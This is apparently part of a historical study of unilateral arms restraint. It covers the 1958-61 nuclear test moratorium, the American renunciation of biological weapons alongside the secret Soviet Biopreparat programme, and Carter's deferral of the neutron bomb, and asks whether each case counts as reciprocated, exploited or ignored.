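The Soviet Union gave up its own halt after about six months, as all three powers hurried to fit in more tests during September and October. It also tested twice in November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower complained publicly in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), but the Americans kept to their suspension and the Soviet tests stopped.

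### Earthquakes and bad faith

The Geneva talks soon stalled over inspection. Underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviets at first insisted on what amounted to a veto over the visits.

In January 1959 the United States announced that new data showed underground tests were much harder to identify than the Geneva scientists had thought. Dulles foresaw that this would look to the Soviets like "a breach of faith", and Soviet delegates dismissed it as a diversion. They were right to challenge the figures, because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The analysts' work was so secret that a review found the mistake only several years later. As far as the documents show, the error was honest, but it was also what one would expect from a government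 looking for an excuse to back out.

The Americans had a similar problem in judging the Soviets, whose resistance to inspectors looked like a wish to keep the option of cheating. Khrushchev gave another explanation in his memoirs, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Memoirs are poor evidence of motive, although this would be an unflattering thing to invent. If it is true, the Soviets were hiding weakness, which the Americans had no way to distinguish from hiding tests. Soviet scientists added to the difficulty by privately accepting American claims about how to muffle an explosion but publicly denying them, according to Harold Brown, an adviser to the American delegation.

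On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would lapse in two days. The United States would then be free to test, but it would continue to refrain voluntarily and would give notice before resuming. The Pentagon had wanted to resume, but Vice President Nixon observed that this would be awkward before a planned summit and a presidential trip to the Soviet Union. For the remaining 20 months of the pause, the United States was no longer bound even by its own original offer. Khrushchev had held that the Soviet Union would not resume unilaterally, according to Time's *Russia*, which appeared after he abandoned that position.

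France never joined the halt. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and tested three more by the end of April 1961. The West still counted as holding back if the sender was the United States and Britain, but this is less clear if the sender was NATO, to which France also belonged.

In spring 1960 the negotiators came close to a deal that would have banned most tests and suspended small underground ones. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled the remaining details collapsed.

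### Secret experiments at Los Alamos

In June 1959 two designers at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, reported a possible flaw in several weapons that were in service or about to enter it. If an accident set off a weapon's conventional explosive at a single point, a nuclear explosion might follow. Full nuclear tests could have shown whether the flaw was real, but the moratorium ruled them out.

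The laboratory proposed *hydronuclear* experiments instead. Scientists would detonate the conventional explosive around too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion. They would repeat the experiment with slightly more of the material each time, until they could detect the beginnings of a chain reaction. They could work out from the results whether the real weapon was safe.

According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), Eisenhower approved the programme on the understanding that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. A message to Los Alamos dated 31 December 1959 explained that the moratorium allowed such work because it was "not a nuclear weapon test". The first experiment took place on 12 January 1960. Los Alamos carried out 35, the largest of which released the energy of four-tenths of a pound of explosive. A second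 laboratory, Livermore, carried out a smaller number in Nevada.

Whether the small experiments at Los Alamos broke the moratorium depends on what counts as a test. The United States had no policy on them when the moratorium began, and later decided unilaterally that they were allowed. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, wanted his staff to be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy". Eisenhower said publicly in December 1959 that "laboratory-type experiments" would continue, but officials kept the experiments secret and had an announcement ready in case they needed one. Almost nobody outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until George Kistiakowsky, a former White House science adviser, published a memoir in 1976.

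Thorn and Westervelt published their account through Los Alamos, and they use the episode to argue that a test ban can cause serious trouble for a country that relies on nuclear weapons. They therefore had a reason to present the experiments as necessary and innocent. They argue that such experiments contribute essentially nothing to the design of new weapons of the most modern type. But besides addressing safety, the experiments helped scientists study how uranium and plutonium behave, and the programme preserved some of the skills the laboratory needed when full testing resumed.

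The safety problem seems to have been real. In at least one weapon, the laboratory was able to substitute a safer design that it had happened to test before the moratorium. When an American bomber later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the explosive in one of its bombs detonated without producing a nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the change.

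A Soviet official who learned of the experiments at the time would have had little reason to accept the American explanation. American officials did not give the Soviets the benefit of the doubt either. In July 1961, when the United States had been running its experiments for 18 months, McNamara warned in *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President’s Adviser on Disarmament* that the Soviets were less likely than the Americans to refrain from "experiments" that the United States might call "tests".

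The following month Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked for a higher limit on laboratory tests, because the Soviets might well be working to a much higher one. *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8* gives the limit at the time as ten pounds. Kennedy raised it to one ton, about 200 times as much, after the discussion recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*. At that meeting John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, quoted Khrushchev as saying "it all depends on what you mean by testing". Los Alamos never came close to the new limit during the moratorium, which ended three weeks later.

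### The summer of 1961

Kennedy had asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky whether the United States needed to test. The panel did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly since 1958. It had seen suspicious activity that might have been innocent, and thought that American intelligence could have missed underground tests entirely. According to the summary in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, nothing the military wanted to test was so urgent that a reasonable delay would be critical.

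Like the panel, McNamara did not know whether the Soviets were testing, but he reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that the United States should assume they might be, because they had a motive to test, could do it undetected and kept rejecting inspection. He and the panel also disagreed about who would gain from a halt that both sides observed.

| Who tests | Panofsky panel's forecast | McNamara's forecast |
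|---|---|---|
| Neither side | The United States keeps some lead for a time | The Soviets may gain, by learning American secrets and by stretching the meaning of "experiment" |
| Only the Soviets, in secret | They could take the lead in as little as three to four years of extensive testing | They make significant advances and might even neutralise the American deterrent |
| Both sides | The two reach about the same level | The advances probably matter more to the United States |

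McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the military view had a common fault. He told Kennedy that professional soldiers tend to think about what their own side can do with a new weapon and play down what the enemy can do with the same opportunity.

Kennedy worried more about world opinion than about falling behind. On 27 July he decided to send his negotiator, Arthur Dean, back to Geneva for a last try. Bundy (1961) recorded the plan the next day in *Memorandum by the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. The plan also allowed for quiet stand-by preparations for tests in 1962 or later. By 8 August Kennedy was telling the National Security Council that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", but that the United Nations was a serious problem.

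The Soviet government was probably making its own decision at about the same time. In the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961), American analysts dated the decision to late July and thought that the Soviets had been preparing test sites for many months in case they needed them. They inferred this a week after the first explosion, without a Soviet record of the decision. They believed that in the spring Moscow had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame, but that by July or August this no longer looked likely, so the Soviets had to choose for themselves. Before the resumption, Kistiakowsky had also thought that the Russians were impatiently hoping the Americans would test.

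The analysts gave two motives for the decision. Soviet weapons designers had more and more that they wanted to test, especially for missile defence, and Khrushchev wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) also attributed the decision to his extreme concern that his chances of winning concessions were shrinking. A Soviet diplomat, Igor Usatchev, told an American counterpart that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to America's more advanced weapons programme. He said the United States had carried out more than a hundred tests to the Soviet Union's 70. The American total was actually closer to 200. Moscow could therefore see the moratorium as preserving an American lead, as Bethe's group had predicted in 1958.

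None of this makes it likely that the Soviet Union joined the halt in 1958 as a trick. Its conduct in the last few months is harder to excuse. British officials complained that the Russians must have been preparing to test while they were still negotiating, according to a newspaper report from the time in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. The American estimate supports this. But the Soviet Union could have prepared in case the talks failed without having decided to test. McNamara had proposed that the United States prepare too, though he wanted to announce it, partly because the news would probably leak anyway.

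American intelligence had been watching for secret underground tests. The Panofsky panel was uncertain whether any had taken place, and in early August the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had nothing important to add. Khrushchev had hinted at new tests when he told McCloy that the Soviet military was pressing him and that 100-megaton bombs would be an economical use of his large rockets. But on the afternoon of 30 August Kennedy was still telling reporters that Dean would continue in Geneva for another week. Within minutes of the press conference, aides called senior officials to the White House because the United States had intercepted a transmission from the Soviet news agency TASS. That evening TASS announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. Chandlee's *Scooping the Soviet Press* tells the story from the intelligence side.

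Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded on 3 September by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September after learning of a third Soviet explosion, and Khrushchev formally rejected the proposal on 9 September. "What choice did we have?" Kennedy asked his ambassador to the United Nations. He had wanted the first American test to be larger than the first Soviet one, which the Americans estimated at 100 to 150 kilotons, but the test, on 15 September, yielded 2.6 kilotons.

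### What the Soviet Union gained

Once the Soviets resumed testing, they set off 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton, according to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), a history for the US Department of Energy. An American count from that period relies on what American monitors detected, and Russian lists published after the Cold War are longer. The biggest test came on 30 October. Khrushchev had announced it as 50 megatons, and Bethe's panel of American weapons scientists later put it at 58.

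The same panel looked at what the Soviets had learned. The State Department's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, January 16* describes their technology as highly sophisticated and their understanding of thermonuclear weapons as solid. At least two devices were modest but significant improvements on those of 1958. Three others appeared to be 1958 designs undergoing proof tests, which suggests that the Soviets had gone through the moratorium with weapons they had not fully tested. The panel also thought the Soviets would need more tests to match American technology in lightweight warheads.

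The press was more alarmed than officials were. Time's *The Atom* reported substantial Soviet advances, particularly towards a missile that could shoot down other missiles, and a threat to the American lead in explosive power per pound. When Kennedy and Macmillan met in Bermuda in December 1961, their experts agreed that the United States still had the overall advantage, but that the Soviets might take it within two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere. McNamara, who had warned strongly against the moratorium, advised Kennedy in mid-1962 that a complete test ban would probably favour the United States.

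The clearest Soviet gain was a head start of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing. The Americans had let much of their testing organisation fall apart during the halt, as described by Ogle and by Thorn and Westervelt, and did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962. Kennedy chose some of the delay because he was reluctant to face the political consequences, and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, saw no critical need for atmospheric tests in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*.

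The moratorium is certainly a case of reversed restraint. It can also fairly be called exploited, if that means the Soviets gained some advantage by preparing to test while the Americans did not. The evidence doesn't support the stronger charges that the Soviets tested in secret throughout the moratorium or that they overtook the United States.

### When to measure the outcome

The label also depends on when one stops the clock.

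| Date of measurement | What has happened by then | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| June 1958 | The Soviet Union has halted, and the United States is still testing | Ignored |
| Late October 1958 | The Soviet Union is testing again, with a joint halt due to begin | Reversed, but about to be reciprocated |
| December 1960 | All three powers have held off for two years | Reciprocated |
| December 1961 | The Soviet Union has completed a large series, and the United States is testing underground | Reversed and partly exploited |
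| December 1963 | The three powers have banned every kind of test except underground ones | Reversed, but arguably a step towards a treaty |

Judging the moratorium at a later date reveals consequences that were invisible at first, but it also brings in more causes unrelated to the restraint. An analyst can get the verdict they want by waiting for a treaty to call it a success or stopping just after the breakdown to call it a failure. The right date also depends on the question. The years of the halt itself show whether governments can refrain from testing and whether their rivals will do the same. They did so for almost three years, despite strong pressure from weapons laboratories and the military. Evidence of whether rivals believed one another has to come from what officials wrote at the time, whatever treaty followed. Only the question of what the moratorium eventually achieved requires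 looking at later years.

The answer to that question depends on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three powers signed on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. There is a good argument that it grew out of the moratorium. The halt and the Geneva talks were parts of one offer, due to begin on the same day. The Americans first proposed an atmospheric ban at those talks in April 1959, after the argument over earthquakes had made a complete ban look difficult, and they proposed versions of it again in 1961 and 1962. The two sides also spent years learning what each could accept on inspection. In 1960 the Americans and British wanted about 20 visits a year and the Soviets offered three. By early 1963 Kennedy would have settled for five.

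The halt probably also made atmospheric testing harder to defend. Time reported that after the Soviet announcement, even anti-bomb campaigners who normally reserved their anger for the United States turned on Moscow. When Kennedy finally approved atmospheric tests in 1962, he worried that one in Nevada might produce a mushroom cloud people could photograph.

One argument against a causal link is that Khrushchev rejected a limited ban outright until late spring 1963, though he had known about the idea for four years. The moratorium therefore can't explain why he changed his mind. The Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's initiative that June and the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing are more likely causes. The two superpowers had also tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, which may have made atmospheric tests easier to give up and so contributed more to the treaty than the moratorium did.

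The breakdown may have delayed an agreement. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on the same three kinds of test and an open-ended halt to underground tests while the parties worked out a control system. The Americans and British rejected the proposal early in 1962. They had just seen one uninspected halt collapse and were unlikely to want another. But McNamara had opposed such halts before the collapse, so they might have refused anyway.

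The moratorium probably supplied much of the content of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, though the treaty's timing owed more to later events. Even on this favourable reading, the moratorium offers little evidence about trust between rivals, because each power could detect atmospheric explosions with its own instruments and did not have to take a rival's word or admit its inspectors. A ban on underground tests would have required one or the other, and the negotiators left those tests out of the treaty.

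## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

A laboratory that grows bacteria, unlike an atmospheric nuclear test, gives off no signal that a rival can detect from a distance, and it can look much the same from outside whether it makes vaccines or weapons. The United States nevertheless gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. People often cite this as a success, even though the Soviet government was approving the largest biological weapons programme any country has run at about the same time as its diplomats were settling the treaty's text.

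Bidgood and Revill, whose study for UNIDIR uses the renunciation as one of its three cases, observe that unilateral measures are quicker and more flexible than treaties but usually lack joint monitoring. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that followed the renunciation, also lacked joint monitoring.

### What Nixon gave up

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and confine its work to defence, such as vaccines. In testimony to Congress titled *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) calls the announcement highly unusual and unanticipated. The United States was giving up a capability it certainly had. It had run a weapons programme since 1943, with its own laboratories and production plant, and had carried out large tests with live germs over the Pacific during the 1960s.

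The United States may not have wanted the weapons it gave up. Most of Nixon's advisers thought the country could do without them. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they can't stop an advancing army, and the wind can carry them the wrong way. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Some scientists added that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help poorer countries, so the United States would gain if nobody developed it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, quotes the official reason for closing the programme as "BW lacked military usefulness".

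The American renunciation is therefore fairly weak evidence that states can forgo weapons they want. It may also have been a weak signal, since in models of costly signalling a rival learns little when a state gives up something it doesn't need.

Parts of the decision could have given a suspicious observer grounds for doubt. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) replaced the term "chemical and biological warfare" with two others, "Chemical Warfare Program" and "Biological Research Program". The United States kept its chemical weapons, though it had stopped making new ones, and continued biological research for defence, some of which involved studying how an attack would work.

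It was unclear whether the renunciation covered toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. They could be classed as biological because of their origin, or as chemical because they don't multiply or spread from person to person. The Army could have kept making them by classing them as chemical, which would have made the renunciation look like a change of name. Nixon renounced toxins as well on 14 February 1970.

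Britain had already abandoned its own biological weapons, perhaps in the late 1950s, without announcing it. The date is uncertain even in Leitenberg's lecture slides (CISSM, 2019). The Soviet Union could hardly have reciprocated a halt it hadn't been told about, and a list of cases drawn from public announcements would omit the British one.

### A convention without inspectors

Britain had already proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon announced the American renunciation. Negotiators had previously dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, and the Americans had opposed separating them in 1967 and 1968. The Soviet Union also opposed separating them until 1971. The renunciation removed any American reason to resist a ban.

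The British draft would have banned research for weapons and provided for on-site inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text and deleted both provisions. The final text banned developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons, with an exception for protective and other peaceful work. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Rosenberg notes in *Allergic Reaction* that the lack of verification became an evident weakness almost at once, as people realised what biotechnology might contribute to weapons.

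The United States helped to remove inspectors from the treaty, so their absence does not show that the Soviet Union was planning to cheat. American officials had already given up the weapons whatever others did, and may have thought that even an unenforceable ban was better than none.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in February 1975, it said it had no biological weapons to declare.

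### How the Soviet programme grew

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, when hardly any other country did. By the late 1960s the work was stagnating. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later helped run the expanded programme, claimed the military command had considered closing the old one. Soviet biology had also fallen far behind, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and had it suppressed.

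Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with influence over Brezhnev, saw that weapons could pay for a revival of Soviet biology. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee that the new molecular biology was vital to national defence. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a later defector who had heard about the memorandum from friends but had not read it. Ovchinnikov is also supposed to have said that nobody would fund ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal, though former weapons scientists largely agreed that Ovchinnikov was the programme's most influential backer. He had an ally in the armed forces, General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and needed arguments for keeping it.

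Leitenberg puts the Central Committee's approval at the end of 1971. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971, and says that a top secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which would do much of the work under civilian cover. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates the building of the network from the mid-1970s. These dates are compatible if the institutes took a few years to build.

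Biopreparat appeared to be part of the country's civilian biotechnology industry but answered to the General Staff. Its cover story varied with people's level of access. Local people heard that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 percent of the work was civilian. Staff with more access heard that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only those with the highest clearance officially learned that it was developing weapons. At Vector, a large institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 people had that clearance. Domaradskij thought that only a very naive person would have failed to guess the real purpose.

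That makes it hard to say how many people worked on the programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) gives tens of thousands at its peak, but the count for Vector alone could be 30 or 4,200, depending on whether one includes only those who officially knew the work's purpose or everyone employed there. Biopreparat was also only one part of the system. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran other parts, and together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities.

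The programme prepared weapons from the germs that cause diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, and prepared other weapons to attack livestock and crops. Its scientists also tried, with some success, to produce strains that would defeat drugs and vaccines, but in 1990 the stockpiled weapons still used older, unmodified strains. At least seven or eight plants stood ready to make thousands of tons within a year if a major war seemed likely. Leitenberg found no evidence of a missile that could carry the weapons to the United States, and bombers could reach only Alaska, so he infers that the targets were in Europe and China.

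### How it came to light

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk. The plant belonged to the Ministry of Defence, not to Biopreparat. The wind carried the spores over part of the city and several villages, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven formal protests, and the Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente. Shortly after the accident, the Soviet government moved the plant's production to Kazakhstan.

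The outbreak aroused suspicion but did not settle the matter. The programme began to unravel when Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. (Zilinskas gives March, but Hoffman and Leitenberg give late October.) On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), took the programme's draft reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

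British and American leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as 15 times over the next 14 months. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. Hoffman is cautious about how much Gorbachev knew before May 1990, when Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent him a selective account of it. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the programme was offensive and illegal. Gorbachev kept his promise of a nuclear test moratorium, which Reagan had dismissed as propaganda, while his government broke another promise, so it is hard to classify leaders as simply sincere or insincere.

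The Politburo had been discussing the biological programme since November 1986. In his slides, Leitenberg attributes this to the negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty, which made Soviet leaders expect foreign visitors at their sites. The leaders planned to destroy the stockpiles and keep the research. Military officials obtained repeated delays, and destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. So the prospect of inspection caused at least some movement, while Nixon's renunciation 17 years earlier had led to no documented movement.

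Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme that violated the convention. Leitenberg says the Americans forced the admission. In April Yeltsin decreed that the programme was over, but he left its managers in their posts. Alibek defected that autumn and gave the West a second insider's account, this time from near the top of Biopreparat. In September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open its military laboratories, but the negotiations over access broke down by 1996, and nobody outside Russia knows whether all the work has stopped.

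### What Moscow made of the renunciation

Much of this history comes from Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who spent about a decade on a book about the Soviet programme and interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that they could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons. The Russian military archives are closed, and the scientists who talked did not have the clearance to know what leaders were thinking. Any account of how Soviet leaders interpreted Nixon's decision is therefore partly guesswork.

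Some evidence suggests that Soviet officials did not believe the United States had given up biological weapons. In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the minister of health, led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained of the visit's "superficiality". A reporter who covered it wondered whether the Russians suspected that the weapons research was continuing. But if Leitenberg's date is right, the Central Committee had approved the expansion of the Soviet programme some eight months earlier, so even a very convincing tour could not have prevented that decision.

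All the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed recalled briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them without proof that the United States was still developing biological weapons. The briefings show what the KGB wanted the scientists to think, but not what it believed, since the claim could have motivated staff just as well if the KGB knew it was false. Soviet public accusations are no better evidence of what the Soviet government believed. It had been inventing stories of American germ warfare since 1949, and internal documents from 1953 show that its charges about the Korean War were fraudulent.

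American intelligence had given some Soviet officials a reason to doubt Nixon's word. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research, hoping to mislead Soviet weapons scientists. After November 1969 they added the claim that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive biological programme. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how they passed the story through Dmitri Polyakov, an officer in Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) who was working for the Americans. The White House and the CIA apparently found out only in 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg could not find out whether the FBI sent a closing message, or what it might have contained.

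The United States was thus publicly saying that it had stopped while covertly telling Soviet intelligence that it had not. An intelligence service would probably trust information it thought it had stolen more than a public statement.

Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, notes that the Soviet leadership stepped up its biological work in January 1973, after the false reports had arrived. The reports had also arrived before the decision of late 1971, so the deception could have mattered, but the timing doesn't prove that it did. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had no effect on the decision to violate the convention. He points out that the available Politburo documents never mention it, though most of these date from 1986 or later and are poor evidence of motives in 1971. Better evidence is that none of the surviving accounts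 of the scientists' 1971 memorandum mentions the deception, and none of his informants had heard of it.

His book with Zilinskas, however, calls the operation "a horrendous mistake" and suggests that the false reports may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production. The two positions are compatible if the reports affected how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it cheated.

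Belief probably also varied with rank. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and the GRU must have known that the American programme had ended, because they saw the raw intelligence. But that intelligence included Polyakov's reports. A better argument for his view is that Soviet intelligence never found an American weapons site in the two decades after 1971. A determined believer could still argue that the Americans had moved the work into universities and private companies. That would have seemed plausible in Moscow, where the government was hiding its own weapons work behind a civilian industry.

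### Exploited, disbelieved or irrelevant

One reading is that the Soviet Union exploited American restraint. With the American programme ended, a secret Soviet one could produce weapons that nobody would be preparing to defend against. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, described an attitude on the part of Foreign Minister Gromyko and the defence ministry that Leitenberg summarises as pure cynical deception. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and would continue massive military programmes in the meantime. The Soviet Union also made use of American openness. One of its bomb designs closely resembles an American one from declassified documents.

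It is harder to say what the Soviet Union gained. A secret weapon can't deter anyone, and this one could not reach most of the United States. Leitenberg's slides raise the possibility that the programme was procurement out of control, with a huge capacity for research and production but no clear plan for using the results. But the definition of exploitation does not require the gain to have been worth the money, and the Soviet Union did acquire an arsenal that the United States had given up, without the Americans knowing.

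Soviet disbelief in the American renunciation would explain the briefings and the cool reception of the tour, but it explains the treaty less well. A government that feared a hidden American programme had reason to demand inspections, but Soviet negotiators helped remove them from the treaty. This doesn't rule out disbelief, because the Soviets may have valued their own secrecy more than knowing what the Americans were doing, as Khrushchev apparently had over nuclear tests.

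On the remaining view, the Soviet programme would have grown whatever Nixon did. It was four decades old, and the new genetics had attracted ambitious scientists with a strong interest in military funding. Some former weapons scientists also believed that the intended target was China, a hostile and very populous neighbour. Garthoff found an index entry for a top secret decree of August 1967, more than two years before the renunciation, that called for Soviet preparations to match an American chemical and biological programme.

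The 1967 decree fits this view less well than it seems to. If the Soviet Union was preparing because the Americans were, then believing that the Americans had stopped should have weakened its case for continuing. Some people in the defence ministry already thought that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their argument. Smirnov probably answered them by arguing that the Americans had only continued their programme in secret. If so, the programme's advocates needed others to doubt the American halt in order to win the argument, whether or not they doubted it themselves.

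The most plausible account combines all three. Scientific ambition and military habit produced the proposal, claims about a hidden American programme helped it through the bureaucracy, and the people who signed the convention knew they were deceiving the other parties. But someone compiling a list of precedents usually has to reduce the explanation to one word, and the choice affects what readers can learn from the case.

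| Reading | Did Moscow believe the United States had stopped? | Label for the renunciation | Implication for a later sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint was exploited | Yes | Exploited | Convincing a rival is not enough to make it hold back |
| Restraint was disbelieved | No | Ignored | Stronger proof might have changed the response |
| The programme would have grown anyway | It made no difference | Ignored | The case reveals little about how rivals interpret restraint |

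Soviet leaders could have deliberately exploited the renunciation, as in the top row, only if they believed it was real. Such exploitation would be the worst outcome for reciprocity, but it would also mean that a rival had read restraint as sincere. Biopreparat therefore cannot prove both that Moscow doubted Nixon and that Moscow took advantage of him, unless the two claims refer to different people in Moscow.

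It also helps to treat the renunciation and the convention as separate cases. Nixon's renunciation in 1969 placed no obligation on the Soviet Union, but the convention did, and the Soviet Union violated it on a vast scale. It therefore makes sense to count the convention as exploited, with some confidence, and the renunciation as unreciprocated, with the reason unknown. Neither counts as reversed, because the United States did not resume making biological weapons even after it learned about Biopreparat. Its advisers had judged in 1969 that it could do without them, and the Soviet deception did not change that.

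### A count in 1980 and a count in 1993

An analyst listing cases of restraint in 1980 would probably have recorded this one as reciprocated. The United States had destroyed its weapons, the Soviet Union had signed and ratified a ban, and no Soviet insider had reported a violation. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on Soviet biological weapons during the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". Sverdlovsk was a reason for doubt, but the Soviet Union had an innocent explanation and no outsider could inspect the site. By 1993, after two defectors' accounts and a Russian president's confession, the analyst would have had to reclassify the case as unreciprocated because of new evidence about what the Soviet Union had already been doing in the 1970s.

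According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union cheated successfully for 18 years. Such delays in detection make the success rate of treaties look higher than it is. Suppose that ten similar treaties took effect in 1972, that rivals secretly broke three of them, and that each violation had a 5 percent chance of being discovered in any year. By 1980 an analyst could expect to know about one violation, and would report that 90 percent of the treaties had held. By 1993 the analyst could expect to know about two, and would report 80 percent. The true rate is 70 percent throughout. These numbers are invented, and real discoveries don't come at a steady pace. The discovery of the Soviet programme depended on a defector and was confirmed only after the Soviet state collapsed. But recent agreements without inspection will generally look better than they are, because people have had less time to find the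 cheating.

Later evidence can also show that an accusation was wrong. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. According to Leitenberg's slides, the Soviet programme produced no such toxins. An alert critic writing in 1982 might therefore have listed both Sverdlovsk and yellow rain as Soviet violations, and been right only about Sverdlovsk.

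A count that relied on official statements would have changed again. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission, and it has since maintained that the Soviet Union carried out only the defensive research the convention allows.

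## Carter's deferral of the neutron bomb

In April 1978 President Carter put off deciding whether to produce the neutron bomb and said the decision would depend partly on Soviet behavior. This was a weaker form of restraint than Nixon's outright renunciation of biological weapons. Critics have treated the episode as proof that restraint looks weak. It may be better evidence of what a rival can learn when a state leaves unclear what it is giving up, why, and what it wants in return.

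### A weapon for stopping tanks

A neutron bomb, or enhanced radiation weapon, is a small hydrogen bomb with less blast and more radiation than a standard one. American physicists thought of it in 1958. By the 1970s the US Army wanted it for artillery shells and for the Lance, a missile with a range of up to 78 miles. If the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies invaded West Germany, the radiation would disable their tank crews, and the weaker blast would do less damage to nearby towns. The Pact had many more tanks than NATO, so the weapon was more useful to NATO than to the Soviet Union.

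Supporters thought a less destructive weapon made a more believable threat and so a better deterrent. Opponents feared it would tempt commanders to use nuclear weapons early, and that a small nuclear exchange would grow into a large one. West Germans had reason to accept both arguments, because nuclear deterrence protected them but any nuclear battle would probably take place in their country.

The United States told its allies about the neutron bomb in 1976 and heard no objections. On 6 June 1977, Walter Pincus reported in the Washington Post that the government's energy research budget contained money for a "neutron killer warhead". *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (Viola 2015), a dissertation based on declassified records, reports that neither Carter nor his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had known about the programme. The weapon soon became known as the bomb that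 killed people and spared buildings. Egon Bahr, a leading member of West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt's party, called it "a symbol of the perversion of thought". *Germany and the politics of the neutron bomb, 1975-1979* (Spohr Readman 2010) argues that the dispute between Schmidt and Bahr turned a secret matter of government into a public debate.

American politicians were divided too. *The Neutron Warhead*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, reports that members of Congress voted 43 to 42 in a closed session to let the president decide whether to produce the weapon. The final law provided the money but required Carter to certify that production was in the national interest.

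The Soviet Union worked hard to stop the weapon. The Soviet-backed World Peace Council held a week of action in August 1977, and the Dutch Communist Party ran a campaign that eventually collected 1.2 million signatures. The CIA later estimated that duplicating the whole Soviet effort would cost the American government over $100 million. In *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis*, a study of Dutch, German and American records, van Dijk (2015) considers this estimate high, since East Germany seems to have spent only about half a million guilders, or some $250,000.

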